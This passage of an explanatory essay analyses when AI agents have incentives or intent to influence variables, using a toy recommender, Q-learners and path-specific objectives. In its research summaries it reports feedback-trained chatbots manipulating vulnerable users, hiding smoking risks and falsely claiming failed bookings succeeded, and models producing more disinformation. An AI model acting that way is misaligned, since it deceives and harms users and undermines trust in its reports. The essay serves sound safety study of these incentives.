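He chooses programme 1. If somebody guaranteed the five schools, programme 2 would be worth 5 + 5 − 1 = 9 and he would switch to it. Guaranteeing the four clinics would not make him switch. So if programme 2 is among the alternatives, he intends to support only schools. If the only alternative is doing nothing, he would give up programme 1 only if somebody guaranteed both the schools and the clinics, so he intends to support both. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner prefer the second answer and suggest that a default action is often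 the natural comparison, though they leave the choice to the modeller.

Whether an effect counts as intended also depends on which variables the modeller chooses. If the collision and the death are separate variables, the person who throws the switch in the loop version of the trolley problem intends only the collision, but if one variable covers both, he also intends the death. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner think a single variable is appropriate if the agent cannot imagine hitting the man without killing him.

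Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's condition on smaller sets can also leave out an agent's goal. Suppose studying lowers a student's utility by 1, good grades raise it by 10, and the job she gets because of those grades raises it by another 10. Guaranteeing the grades would also guarantee the job, so that alone would remove her reason to study. The definition therefore implies that she intends to get good grades but not to get the job. They correct this by adding a variable for her sense of accomplishment, which separates her enjoyment of good grades from their use in getting the job. But a modeller would only know to add the variable after noticing that the first answer was wrong.

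*The Reasons that Agents Act* (Ward, MacDermott and colleagues, 2024) adapts the idea to machine learning systems. In its basic example, Bob burns down his garage to collect the insurance money and destroys Alice's car in the process. He would not have started the fire if he had been going to get the money anyway, but he would still have started it if the car had been going to be destroyed anyway. He therefore intended to get the money but not to destroy the car, although he knew the fire would destroy it.

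Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner also define which outcome an agent intended, not only which variable it intended to affect. They count an outcome as intended if the agent intends to affect the variable and the outcome is the best of those it considers possible. This works for a doctor whose risky operation kills the patient. The doctor intended the patient to survive, because the doctor intended to affect whether the patient lived, and survival was the best possible outcome.

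Ward and colleagues object that the definition fails for a recommender that earns the most when users fall asleep with the app running. The definition implies that the recommender intends this outcome because it is the best one, even though the recommender can't make anybody fall asleep. It also implies that the recommender doesn't intend users to watch in the ordinary way, even though it chooses its videos to get them to do so.

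They solve this by guaranteeing an outcome only for particular settings of the background terms, and for no more settings than necessary. This excludes a user who would have fallen asleep whatever the recommender showed. They prove that an agent intends an outcome only if, in the agent's own model of the world, its decision actually caused that outcome.

Intent depends on beliefs, so the agent's own model matters. Both papers discuss a man who is driving to his uncle's house to kill him. He loses control of the car and runs over a pedestrian, who turns out to be the uncle. He wanted his uncle dead and caused his death, but he did not intend to kill him by running over the pedestrian. An instrumental control incentive normally depends on the analyst's model of the world, whatever the agent believes.

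An agent may still be responsible for a side effect it did not intend. Ward and colleagues define what lawyers call direct intent, which requires that the agent wanted the outcome. Indirect intent also covers side effects that are almost certain. Someone who blows up a plane for the insurance money indirectly intends to kill the people on board. By that standard, a recommender that could predict the family quarrels would indirectly intend them. An impact incentive is closer to indirect intent, although it does not require the agent to foresee anything.

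### Additive and subtractive intent

Carey calls the guarantee test additive intent, because it adds the better policy's effect on a variable to the worse policy. He also introduces the reverse test, subtractive intent, which takes that effect away from the better policy. Let D = 1 be the better decision and D = 0 the worse one. For a single mediator, the conditions are:

- **Additive intent:** v(0,1) ≥ v(1,1). The worse decision catches up if the mediator takes the value it would have had under the better one.
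- **Subtractive intent:** v(1,0) ≤ v(0,0). The better decision loses its lead if the mediator takes the value it would have had under the worse one.

The table gives the four values for the examples so far, and for the polarising post that makes every user both angry and afraid when either emotion is enough to get a click:

| Variable | Better decision, v(1,1) | Worse decision, v(0,0) | Worse decision with the better one's effect, v(0,1) | Better decision with the worse one's effect, v(1,0) |
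|---|---|---|---|---|
| Family quarrels | 0.48 | 0.32 | 0.32 | 0.48 |
| Attendance | 70 | 66 | 60 | 76 |
| Opinion | 0.48 | 0.32 | 0.37 | 0.28 |
| Anger | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

Quarrels fail both tests, as a side effect should, and so does attendance. Giving the offline lecture the online lecture's lower attendance makes it worse, and giving the online lecture the offline lecture's higher attendance makes it even better than the offline one. So the lecturer does not put the lecture online in order to affect attendance, even though there is an instrumental control incentive on attendance.

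Opinion fails the additive test, since 0.37 is below 0.48, but passes the subtractive one, since 0.28 is below 0.32. If users would become as agitated as the polarising post makes them whichever post they saw, the recommender would still show the polarising post, because agitated users click on it more. Agitating them is therefore not the whole reason for choosing it. But if users would stay as calm as the neutral post leaves them whichever post they saw, the recommender would do better to show the neutral post, so its choice of the polarising post depends on being able to agitate them.

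The subtractive verdict seems more important for designers worried about manipulation. It implies that the recommender would have no reason to prefer the polarising post to the neutral one if the polarising post could not agitate anyone more than the neutral one does.

Both conditions can be stated in terms of indirect effects. Additive intent requires the pure indirect effect, v(0,1) − v(0,0), to be at least as large as the total effect. Subtractive intent requires the total indirect effect, v(1,1) − v(1,0), to be at least as large as the total effect. In the recommender, the pure indirect effect is 0.05, the total indirect effect is 0.20 and the total effect is 0.16, so only the subtractive condition holds. The results differ because the post and the opinion interact. In a linear model the pure and total indirect effects are equal, so the two conditions always agree. In the lecture, for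 example, both indirect effects are −6 and the total effect is 4, so neither condition holds.

Subtractive intent is also closer to the instrumental control incentive. Both use the same substitution, but the incentive requires only that it change expected utility, in either direction, while subtractive intent requires that it eliminate the lead.

Unlike opinion, anger passes the additive test but fails the subtractive test on its own. Anger alone would bring the neutral post up to one click per user, but removing it would lose no clicks because fear is enough to keep them. However, Carey, like Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner, allows a variable to qualify as part of a larger set. Only removing both emotions would eliminate the lead, so both count as subtractively intended. Both forms of intent therefore detect the redundant means that an instrumental control incentive misses when variables are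 tested one at a time.

Under the rule about larger sets, adding a variable to the model can change whether opinion counts as intended, even if the recommender and its users behave exactly as before. Suppose the modeller adds a variable for how eye-catching the post is, between the post and the clicks, so that it carries the whole direct effect. The neutral post would then match the polarising one if it had both the same effect on opinion and the same eye-catching quality. Matching only the effect on opinion brings the neutral post to 0.37, and matching only the eye-catching quality brings it to 0.28, so neither is enough alone. Opinion now belongs to a smallest sufficient set and counts as additively intended.

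The new answer has some merit. Ward and colleagues describe Alice, who gives to charity to help people, impress her friends and reduce her taxes, but would keep the money if she received only one of these benefits. It would be odd to say that she intends none of them. But the new answer means that a failed additive test can reflect a variable that the modeller left out.

Attendance does not change in the same way. Suppose the modeller adds a variable for the recordings that earn online students their extra ten points. Giving the offline lecture those recordings raises its score to 76, which is already more than 70, so the set does not need to include attendance.

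The results of both tests depend on the alternative chosen. Suppose the recommender could also show the blank post, which calms everybody and gets no clicks. With the blank post's effect on opinion, the polarising post would still earn 0.20 clicks, more than the blank post. The recommender therefore has subtractive intent to influence opinion relative to the neutral post, but not relative to the blank one. Carey's rule for a set of alternatives requires intent relative to every member, so adding the blank post removes the intent. Ward and colleagues' version of the additive test requires only one suitable alternative. An analyst who reports that a system did or did not intend something should therefore state the alternatives.

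The diagram isn't enough to answer these questions. Ward and colleagues prove that the path criterion for an instrumental control incentive also holds for intent, and Carey extends the proof to the subtractive version. The criterion rules out deliberate control of quarrels but doesn't distinguish between attendance and opinion.

### Inferring intent from behaviour

These calculations require the agent's utility function and its model of the world, and we rarely know either for a trained system. Ward and colleagues therefore propose a test that uses only behaviour. The tester observes what the system does, guarantees some outcome of that behaviour, and checks whether the system then acts differently. If it does, the outcome was intended, subject to the same rule about smallest sets.

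This test provably agrees with the definition based on beliefs and utility if the system acts optimally under every possible intervention and prefers its original policy only when that policy is strictly better than the alternative. Without such conditions, any system that reacts to a change in its surroundings could pass the test.

The test is a behavioural version of additive intent, so it would not detect the recommender's dependence on agitation. If we fixed users' opinions as the polarising post leaves them, an optimal recommender would still show that post, because it would get 0.48 clicks and the neutral post 0.37. The subtractive version would fix opinions as the neutral post leaves them. The polarising post would then get 0.28 clicks and the neutral one 0.32, so the recommender would switch. *The Reasons that Agents Act* uses guarantees in all its demonstrations.

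The first reinterprets other researchers' experiments on CoinRun, a video game in which a character runs through a level to collect a coin. In the standard game, the coin is always at the right-hand end. Agents trained on it learned to run to the end of the level, and kept doing so when the researchers put the coin directly in front of them. Ward and colleagues conclude that these agents did not intend to get the coin. Agents trained on levels with the coin in various places stopped running to the end when the coin was in front of them, so Ward and colleagues conclude that these agents did intend to get it.

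The contrast fits the usual explanation that the first group of agents had learned the wrong goal. It is only an approximate test of intent, because the definition requires a setup that guarantees the agent the coin whatever it does, and an agent with a coin in front of it still has to pick the coin up. Ward and colleagues also acknowledge that checking every smallest set of outcomes is infeasible. They say the result shows at least that getting the coin was not a sufficient reason for the first group's behaviour.

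The other demonstrations use GPT-4, a language model that OpenAI released in 2023. Ward and colleagues give it a prompt, add a statement that some outcome has already happened, and compare the replies. They count any difference in meaning as a change of policy. The results are single conversations, without repeated trials or success rates:

- **Medical advice.** A user who may be having a heart attack asks about chewing aspirin. GPT-4 tells him to call for emergency help and not to treat himself. When he adds that an ambulance is on its way, it recommends the aspirin. Ward and colleagues take this as evidence that it intended him to seek medical attention.
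- **A word game.** Ward and colleagues instruct GPT-4 to make the user say "banana". It hints at a long yellow fruit, but stops hinting if the user has already mentioned a banana. If the user mentions an apple instead, it keeps trying.
- **A word game with an intermediate step.** They add that the user will say "banana" only after saying "monkey". GPT-4 first hints at monkeys, and moves on to bananas once the user has said the word.

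The word games are the more convincing cases because the instructions fix the goal in advance and the mention of an apple serves as a comparison. The medical case is harder to interpret. GPT-4 could change its advice because the ambulance guarantees that help is coming, or because it infers something else about the situation, such as that somebody has already taken the symptoms seriously.

Ward and colleagues give an example in which this ambiguity leads to a strange conclusion. A user asks GPT-4 to translate a French text containing instructions for making the explosive C-4, and GPT-4 translates it. When the user adds that he already knows how to make C-4, GPT-4 refuses. Its behaviour changed when the user's knowledge was guaranteed, so a simple application of the test implies that GPT-4 had intended to teach him to make C-4.

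They offer two explanations. GPT-4 may not have recognised what the instructions were for until the user named the explosive, much like the man who did not know that the pedestrian was his uncle. Or it may have recognised their purpose from the start, and the mention of C-4 may have made it give more weight to avoiding harm and less to being helpful. In that case, GPT-4 may have taught the user intentionally.

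Neither explanation attributes the refusal to the user already having the knowledge. A further comparison could have the user name C-4 without claiming to know how to make it. If GPT-4 also refuses then, the name is enough to explain the refusal, and the test has not isolated the effect of the guarantee.

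## How the answer depends on what is modelled as the agent

The tests for incentives and intent start from a diagram in which an analyst has already chosen the decision and the utility. But software often contains several parts that learn from one another, so more than one choice can be reasonable, and the same effect can be a means under one choice and a side effect under another.

### The Q-learner

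Carey describes an example of a Q-learner, which he credits to the AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano. A Q-learner is a program that estimates how much reward each action will lead to and takes the action with the highest estimate. The program observes a state and acts, and its action helps to produce a new state, which determines its reward.

If we model the whole program as an agent that maximises reward, a path runs from the action through the new state to the utility, so the agent may have an instrumental control incentive on the new state. If we instead model only the part that compares estimates as the agent, its utility is the estimate for the chosen action, which depends on the old state and the action. No path to that utility runs through the new state, so the program's influence on the new state counts as a side effect. The program is physically the same in both cases, and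 Carey points out that any harmful influence on the new state may still be finely tuned to the objective.

Suppose the recommender is a Q-learner whose table, learned from past clicks, has an entry of 0.32 for the neutral post and 0.48 for the polarising one. If its utility is clicks, it has an incentive of size 0.20 on opinion. If its utility is the table entry, it has no incentive on opinion, just as it has none on family quarrels, because giving users different opinions leaves the entry at 0.48.

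We can see what is wrong with the second model by changing the environment and letting the program learn again:

- If the polarising post stopped causing quarrels, users would click as before. The table would stay the same and the program would keep showing that post.
- If the polarising post affected opinions only as the neutral post does, it would get 0.28 clicks. The program would learn this and switch to the neutral post, which gets 0.32.

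So the program's choice depends on how posts affect opinions, but not on how they affect quarrels. A model that puts both in the same category has left something out. (The program does have to learn again. With a frozen table, it would show the polarising post in both cases.)

### Finding the agent by experiment

*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) proposes a general method for locating agents based on this kind of experiment. It defines agents, roughly, as systems that would change their policy if their actions had different effects. A rock that happens to be the right size to block a pipe is not an agent, because it would be the same size if the pipe were wider.

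The paper's main example is a mouse in the middle of three squares. It chooses to go left or right, but the floor is icy, and a quarter of the time it slips and ends up on the opposite side. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9. Going right therefore gets the cheese with probability 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.70, and going left with probability 0.30. A mouse that had learned about the change would go left if the cheese were usually on the left instead, or if the cheese were still usually on the right but the ice became so slippery that the mouse usually ended up on the wrong side.

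Kenton and colleagues then cut arrows to find out why the mouse adapts. If getting the cheese no longer depended on where the mouse ended up, the mouse would stop responding to changes in the ice, so its position matters only as a means to the cheese. If the mouse's choice no longer affected its position, it would stop responding to changes in the cheese's location, so it adapts because of the effects of its choice. The method therefore labels the choice as a decision and getting the cheese as a utility. Kenton and colleagues prove that the method recovers the correct diagram under five assumptions, including that agents act optimally after every change.

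An installed thermostat would not adapt if its heater began to cool the room, so it isn't an agent on its own. The thermostat together with its design process is an agent, because its designers would have built it differently if they had known the heater would cool the room. Kenton and colleagues say the same about a trained policy and the training that produced it. This also seems the right way to treat the recommender with a frozen table, whose posts suit its users' reactions only because it learned from those reactions.

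They also apply the method to a close relative of the Q-learner, in which a critic predicts the reward for each action and an actor follows the critic's advice. The method finds two agents. The critic adapts to changes in how actions affect the state, whereas the actor adapts only to the critic's predictions. The single-agent test doesn't apply to a diagram with two agents, although Everitt and colleagues note in their working group post that the actor behaves as if it were trying to control the state. If we merge the two into one agent that maximises reward, the test finds the incentive, so the coarser model is more useful here.

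The utility can contain a similar dependence. Everitt and colleagues proposed rewarding a recommender for the clicks predicted by a user model instead of for actual clicks. In their diagram, no path to the utility passes through the opinions that the posts produce. Kenton and colleagues object that this depends on where the user model came from. If it was fitted to past users' clicks, its predictions already reflect how posts affected those users' opinions. A change in how posts affect opinions would then change the next click records, the predictions based on them, and finally the recommender's choices. Kenton and colleagues conclude that the path criterion is reliable only if the rule for each non-decision variable stays the same when other rules change.

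However, an agent can adapt to a change in a variable without seeking to influence that variable. The lecturer who puts her lecture online despite the fall in attendance would go back to the lecture hall if nobody attended online, because staying online would give her a score of 60 instead of 66. Her choice responds to how the format affects attendance, but lower attendance lowers her score. The experiment shows that a variable matters to a choice, and the sign of the indirect effect is needed to show whether the influence on that variable helps or hurts the agent.

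The method also takes the list of variables as given, so it can catch a mistake within that list but can't be used to choose the list. If the analyst leaves out the true utility, the method labels that utility's direct causes as utilities instead. When a robot and a human share the same utility, it assigns all their decisions to a single agent. Carey adds that the results still depend on which variables the analyst treats as rules and which as ordinary events.

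### Several decisions

A recommender usually shows a user many posts, and its incentive to show one can depend on what it will show next. Everitt and colleagues describe two ways to apply the single-decision test to such a sequence. The first treats the whole policy as one decision, but then the analyst can't say which post an incentive belongs to. The second tests one decision while holding the others fixed, but the result can depend on how they are fixed.

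Carey distinguishes four kinds of incentive at one decision, according to whether the incentive exists under every policy, every optimal policy, some optimal policy or some policy. Each kind implies the next.

His example is a combination lock that opens only on the code 9-9. The agent enters two digits and gets a utility of 1 if the lock opens. If it enters 9 first, the second digit decides whether the lock opens, so there is an incentive to control it. If it enters 8 first, the second digit makes no difference, so there is no incentive. The incentive therefore exists under every optimal policy but not under every policy.

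Other locks, invented here for comparison, separate the remaining cases. The columns show whether there is an incentive to control the second digit:

| What earns utility | Every policy | Every optimal policy | Some optimal policy | Some policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any code ending in 9 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Only 9-9 | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| 9-9, or any code starting with 3 | No | No | Yes | Yes |
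| Any code starting with 3, or 9-9 for half the utility | No | No | No | Yes |

In the third lock, an agent can do equally well by starting with 3, after which the second digit is irrelevant. In the fourth, starting with 3 is strictly better, so only an agent that has already made a mistake has any reason to care about the second digit.

All four locks have the same diagram, with a path from the second decision through the second digit to the utility, so the path criterion gives the same result for each. But Carey proves that the criterion can still rule incentives out. To apply it, we turn every decision except one into an ordinary variable and look for a path from the remaining decision through the variable of interest to a utility. If there is no such path, none of the four kinds of incentive exists at that decision. If there is one, we learn only that some model with this diagram has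 an incentive under some policy.

The difference between these kinds matters during training. A program that still enters 8 first gains nothing from controlling the second digit, and the incentive appears only when it learns to start with 9. Likewise, a recommender may gain nothing from agitating users until it has learned which posts agitated users click on. Designers who find no incentive in an early version should test again as the rest of the policy improves.

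Holding other decisions fixed can also hide an influence on people who adapt. Suppose creators study which kinds of post a recommender promotes and then write more of them. Changing a single recommendation would not affect what they write, because they respond to the recommender's general rule. A test of that recommendation would therefore show no incentive to influence them. Changing the rule would affect what they write, and so what users can click on later. Kenton and colleagues give an abstract example with a similar structure, in which one agent can affect its own utility only by changing how a second agent behaves. Their method does not identify the first as an agent.

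### Learners that don't do what the objective implies

So far the agent has maximised its utility in the true environment. A trained system may not maximise its utility, and the environment it optimises for may not be the true one. Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) showed how this can matter in older experiments, reported in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift*, on learners that can improve their scores by changing the data they will later see. They call an incentive present if a behaviour would improve performance, revealed if the learner would learn that behaviour at above-chance rates with enough capacity and training, and pursued if the learner behaves that way.

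In one of their tests, an agent plays a version of the prisoner's dilemma against its own previous move:

| | Defect now | Cooperate now |
|---|---|---|
| Defected last time | −0.5 | −1 |
| Cooperated last time | 0.5 | 0 |

Defecting always raises the reward in the current round by 0.5 but lowers it in the next by 1. An agent that always cooperates averages 0 per round, while one that always defects averages −0.5. Krueger and colleagues trained their agents to care only about the current round. In a diagram of that objective, no path leads from the current move through the next round to the utility, so the agents should have no incentive to improve the next round and should defect.

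Agents trained in the ordinary way defected. Krueger and colleagues then added population-based training, which runs many learners at once, regularly replaces the worst 20% with copies of learners from the top 20%, and randomly adjusts their training settings. Agents in large populations often learned to cooperate. One reason is that selection was based on reward in the last round of each interval, and a learner that had been cooperating began that round in a better position. Selection therefore favoured cooperation even though each learner was trained to maximise only its immediate reward, so a diagram with a single learner as the agent would have modelled the wrong decision-maker.

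A Q-learner trained without a population also failed, cooperating about 80–90% of the time in three of five runs, so selection was not the only cause. The learner tended to repeat its last move, so most of its cooperative moves followed another cooperative move and earned 0, while most of its defections followed another defection and earned −0.5. Its estimates therefore combined the effect of the current move with that of the previous one, which made cooperation look about as good as defection.

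A more elaborate test used a toy news recommender that predicted which articles users would click. Showing an article made users more interested in its topic, and users who liked what they saw came back more often. Krueger and colleagues ran 20 trials with populations of 20 learners. With population-based training, the recommenders became accurate sooner, and users' interests changed faster and further. Compared with ordinary recommenders of the same accuracy, they changed users more when accuracy was above 60% and less when it was below. Users' interests would have changed no matter what the recommender did, so the experiment measures only how much population-based training added to the change.

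These were very small systems with invented users. They show that a learner can act on an incentive that its stated objective excludes, but not how often current systems do so.

Intent depends on the agent's beliefs, while an instrumental control incentive depends on the true environment. The Q-learner's mistake also shows why this difference matters. Suppose our recommender wrongly estimates that the polarising post gets 0.25 clicks. It will show the neutral post, and a model of its beliefs correctly predicts this. The true environment still contains an incentive of 0.20 on opinion under the optimal policy, which is a warning about what the recommender may do once its estimates improve. If a system's behaviour differs from what the true environment implies, its estimates are worth checking.

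### Do systems trained on feedback influence their users?

If incentive analysis predicts what trained systems do, a system trained on user feedback should influence users when this earns better feedback, but not otherwise. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) tested something close to this in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*. They repeatedly trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a language model with safety training, on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from users simulated by other language models.

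Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds. In therapy-like conversations, the chatbot learned to encourage violence or drug use when users rewarded it for doing so. When only 2% of users did, it learned to recognise them from descriptions of their character and behaved appropriately with nearly everyone else. This fits the clause about contexts in the definition of an instrumental control incentive, because an average over all users would barely show the harmful behaviour.

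But this result isn't quite evidence of the incentive itself. The therapy conversations lasted for one reply, and the users wanted encouragement before the chatbot said anything. Their ratings rewarded the reply directly, so any later harm to their behaviour would be a side effect. Two other settings come closer to control as a means:

- Users asked whether to do something harmful for the first time, such as smoking. The simulated users who went ahead had a good experience and tended to rate the rest of the conversation more highly. The chatbot learned to leave out the dangers, and far more users went ahead. Here the user's action is a mediator between the advice and the rating.
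- Users asked the chatbot to book a ticket, but the booking tool failed where they could not see it. The chatbot learned to claim that the booking had succeeded. The false claim earned good ratings because users believed it.

Williams and colleagues acknowledge that the smoking setup is unrealistic, and none of their experiments involved real users. They found similar behaviour in larger models, with up to 27 billion parameters. Training over as many as ten steps did not significantly increase harm compared with one or two, which they attribute to unstable training. Their results therefore support the prediction for influence that is rewarded within a conversation, but provide little evidence about slow changes in users' opinions.

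A newer experiment weakens the link between harmful content and success. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) trained two language models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, to write sales pitches, campaign statements and social media posts. For each product, candidate or news story, a model wrote two messages, 20 simulated people chose between them, and the model learned from the winner. They then used another language model to look for five kinds of harmful content. The rate of harmful content rose after training for nine of the ten combinations of model and harm.

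Disinformation in Qwen's social media posts had the largest relative increase, 188.6%, rising from 1.66% of posts to 4.79%. The one exception to the increases was disinformation in Llama's posts, which fell from 7.78% to 6.64% or 5.53%, depending on the training method, although the trained models still beat the original. In Qwen's sales pitches, by contrast, one method raised misrepresentation from 0.91% to 1.43%, yet the trained model won only 50.08% of comparisons with the original.

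So the harmful content may have been a means in some cases and a by-product in others. One could test this by removing the false claims from the trained model's messages, leaving the rest unchanged, and seeing whether the audience still prefers them. El and Zou checked one result with people, who chose the trained Llama model's sales pitches over the original model's in 520 of 925 comparisons. This confirms that the training made the pitches more persuasive, but it doesn't show that misrepresentation was the reason.

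*Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026) studied changes in real people over time. Its 992 participants asked language models for advice every day for five days. Some models remembered earlier conversations, some used answers from an initial survey, and some did not personalise their replies. Several changes in how participants interacted with the models came mainly from repeated exposure, not from personalisation. The study did not test training on engagement, so it can't show whether a system would learn to cause such changes. It does show why the reference value matters with real users, because a company that compared its users before and after they started using a personalised model would attribute to personalisation changes that an unpersonalised model also produces.

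### When the arrows are unknown or change

An analyst who has chosen the right agent may still not know the causal structure. In software, Kenton and colleagues' method can recover it by experiment. The analyst holds all but two variables fixed, changes one of the two, and sees whether the other responds. If it does, there is an arrow between them. With real users, this would require setting their opinions directly, which is rarely possible. A cautious analyst can instead draw every plausible diagram and rule out an incentive only if the relevant path is missing from all of them. Carey notes that the diagram may not be needed if there is enough experimental data to calculate the effect itself.

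The analysis is harder when no single diagram fits. On some days a user may read the comments first and they may influence his view of the post, while on others his view of the post may influence how he judges the comments. Drawing both arrows in one diagram would create a loop. If chance determines the order before the recommender acts, we can draw a diagram for each order, and an incentive that both diagrams exclude cannot exist. This approach is less simple if the post itself determines what happens next.

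Suppose the polarising post draws the user into an argument and the neutral post does not. The tone of the argument affects whether he clicks. To calculate the indirect effect through tone, we would have to combine the polarising post with the tone the argument would have had after the neutral post, but there would have been no argument. We could add "no argument" as a possible value of tone, but we would then need to decide how the user would respond to the polarising post if no argument followed. Two analysts could decide differently and get different indirect effects.

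Carey suggests that probability trees or game trees, which branch as events unfold, may describe such situations better than a fixed graph. He leaves developing incentive criteria for these trees to future work.

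## Changing the objective to remove the incentive

Designers can do little about how posts affect opinions or how opinions affect clicks, but they choose what the recommender maximises. They can rewrite its objective to exclude clicks that result from its effect on opinions.

A path-specific objective scores a decision while ignoring its effects through a chosen variable. *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* (Farquhar, Carey and Everitt, 2022) proposed such objectives to protect "delicate" parts of the environment. A variable is delicate if it is hard to specify a reward for it and an agent can easily damage it by deliberately influencing it. Political beliefs are one example, because it may be unethical to rank them. The price of an asset is another, because a program that deliberately influences it may be breaking the law.

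Leaving a delicate variable out of the reward does not protect it. The recommender's reward counts only clicks, and the recommender agitates users anyway.

### Scoring posts with opinions held fixed

To apply a path-specific objective, the designers pick a baseline decision r. The recommender then chooses a post in three steps:

1. Work out what opinion each user would have after the baseline decision.
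2. For each available post, calculate how many clicks it would get from users with those opinions.
3. Show the post with the highest average. Users' opinions then respond to it in the usual way.

The score of a post d is v(d, r). Pearl's natural direct effect of changing from r to d is v(d, r) − v(r, r). Since v(r, r) is the same for every post, the post with the highest score also has the largest natural direct effect from the baseline.

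With the neutral post as the baseline, the calculation treats 20% of users as agitated when scoring either post. The neutral post scores 0.32 and the polarising post 0.28, so the recommender shows the neutral one. The drawback is that actual clicks fall from 0.48 to 0.32 per user.

The incentive disappears under the path criterion because the new score depends on the opinions that the baseline would have produced, so no path leads from the recommender's choice through users' actual opinions to the score. Farquhar and colleagues extend the argument to agents that take many actions. For each action, the designers assume a policy for the agent's later actions and hold the protected variable at its baseline value throughout. When there is more than one step, experiments generally can't determine the score, for the same reasons that apply to other path-specific effects, but a simulator can compute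 it.

### Choosing the baseline

The choice of baseline decides which post wins:

| Baseline | Users agitated | Score of neutral post | Score of polarising post |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everybody stays calm | 0% | 0.30 | 0.20 |
| Neutral post | 20% | 0.32 | 0.28 |
| Post chosen by tossing a coin | 45% | 0.345 | 0.38 |
| Polarising post | 70% | 0.37 | 0.48 |

None of these objectives gives the recommender an incentive to influence opinions. But the recommender chooses the polarising post whenever the baseline leaves more than a third of users agitated, because the calculation holds their agitation fixed. So if a company already shows everybody polarising posts, using its current practice as the baseline would change nothing.

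The neutral and polarising baselines use the same comparisons as the tests for subtractive and additive intent, respectively. Opinion passed the subtractive test but failed the additive one, so the recommender switches posts under the neutral baseline but not under the polarising one.

Farquhar and colleagues recommend taking the baseline from a policy the designers trust, and simulating how the protected variable would develop under it. If that isn't possible, they suggest either using a rule for how the variable usually changes or assuming it stays at its present value. With any of these methods, the baseline must not depend on the agent's action, even indirectly, because such dependence would bring the incentive back.

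They add that the baseline should not depend on the policy the agent is currently learning, since the usual guarantees that training converges would no longer apply. Such a baseline would also make the recommender keep showing whichever kind of post it started with, because it would always score posts using the opinions that its current policy produces. Neutral posts score higher if it starts with neutral posts (0.32 against 0.28), and polarising posts score higher if it starts with polarising ones (0.48 against 0.37).

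Keeping the variable at its present value instead removes the recommender's incentive to agitate users, but it can still exploit agitation that already exists. Suppose the recommender can see each user's mood on arrival. For a calm user, the neutral post scores 0.30 and the polarising one 0.20. For an agitated user, the neutral post scores 0.40 and the polarising one 0.60. The recommender therefore shows the polarising post only to users who arrive agitated.

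### A blocked path and a news recommender

The first experiment in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* shows the same behaviour in a tiny simulated world. An agent's task is to reach an ice cream before it melts. The long path earns a reward of 1, because the ice cream has melted by the time the agent arrives. The short path earns 10, but a person is standing on it. An ordinary agent pushes the person into a river and then takes the short path.

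Farquhar and colleagues protected the person's position by scoring each action as though the person would stay where they were. While the person is on the path, the short path scores nothing, so the agent takes the long one. They then made the agent choose at random 10% of the time. If it happened to push the person into the river, it took the short path afterwards, and its average reward rose from 1 to 1.43. They consider this desirable in many cases, because the agent adapts to what has happened without having planned it. (It also has no reason to help the person out of the river.)

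To measure how well the agents did by human standards, the researchers subtracted 11 from an agent's score for pushing the person, a penalty that none of the agents had trained on. The ordinary agent scored −1, the agent with the path-specific objective scored 1, and the version that sometimes acted at random scored 0.9. In a world this simple, the designers could have included the penalty in the reward, but path-specific objectives are meant for cases where designers don't know what penalty to write.

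The second experiment used the toy news recommender from Krueger and colleagues' study, in which showing an article makes users more interested in its topic. Farquhar and colleagues protected users' interests but not their loyalty to the site, because they saw nothing wrong with winning loyalty through good recommendations. The new score, used to compare recommenders in population-based training, held users' interests at a baseline. Over 100 runs, users' interests drifted less than with the ordinary score, while accuracy and loyalty stayed about the same. The three ways of setting the baseline gave similar results, though a simulated policy did slightly better than the two shortcuts. None added more than 15% to training time.

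But interests still drifted, to some extent even when the recommender chose articles at random. An accurate recommender caused more drift because it kept showing users the topics they already liked. Krueger and colleagues had proposed a different remedy, which moves recommenders between groups of simulated users so that each recommender benefits less from changes it has caused. In the new experiment, this initially reduced drift by slowing learning, but the recommenders eventually became more accurate and caused more drift than before.

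### When the side effect remains

A small change to the original example shows how an agent can do as much harm without the incentive as with it. Suppose calm users click on the polarising post 0.35 times on average instead of 0.20, and the other numbers stay the same. With the neutral post as the baseline, the scores are:

- Neutral post: 0.8 × 0.30 + 0.2 × 0.40 = 0.32
- Polarising post: 0.8 × 0.35 + 0.2 × 0.60 = 0.40

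The recommender now shows everybody the polarising post, and the share of agitated users rises from 20% to 70%. It would have shown the same post if it had been maximising actual clicks, so changing the objective removed the incentive to agitate users but did not reduce the number who became agitated.

Farquhar and colleagues therefore say that their method makes an agent safe only if the protected variable is stable, meaning that actions not aimed at it are unlikely to harm it. They compare a variable that is both manipulable and stable to a puzzle box, which opens easily if you press the right spots but stays shut if you fumble with it or use it as a mallet. They also mention software that makes users type out a command before deleting a project, which prevents accidental deletion but doesn't stop somebody who wants to delete the project.

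They hypothesise that political beliefs may be fairly stable, because people already encounter influences from many directions and can think critically about them. They acknowledge that stability is hard to prove, since a single ordinary behaviour with bad results would disprove it, and no list of harmless behaviours can rule one out. They also describe how beliefs could turn out to be unstable. The content that a user finds most interesting, given his present views, may happen to radicalise him. A recommender whose only objective is to interest him would then radicalise him as a side effect.

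### Predicting clicks from original opinions

To use a path-specific objective on real users, designers need to know how people would have clicked if their opinions had been different. In 2020, Carey and colleagues proposed an early version that rewards the recommender for clicks predicted from a model of users' original opinions.

One suggestion for keeping the effect of changed opinions out of the prediction is to use a model that treats each post as independent of the others. Another is to train the model on data from users who each saw only one post. Both could work if posts change how people respond to later posts, but neither works in the stripped-down recommender, where a post agitates the user before he decides whether to click on it. Even if every user saw a single post, the data would show 0.48 clicks for the polarising post, and the model would learn that number.

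In his thesis, Carey changes the baseline from users' original opinions to the opinions they would have after seeing inert posts. This accounts for opinion changes that would have happened anyway. The recommender still has an incentive to increase the clicks users would make if they held these hypothetical opinions, and therefore to find posts that people want.

### Armstrong and Holtman on counterfactual objectives

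AI safety researchers Stuart Armstrong and Rebecca Gorman objected to the 2020 proposal in *Counterfactual control incentives* (2021), arguing that a system could satisfy the new objective and keep manipulating people.

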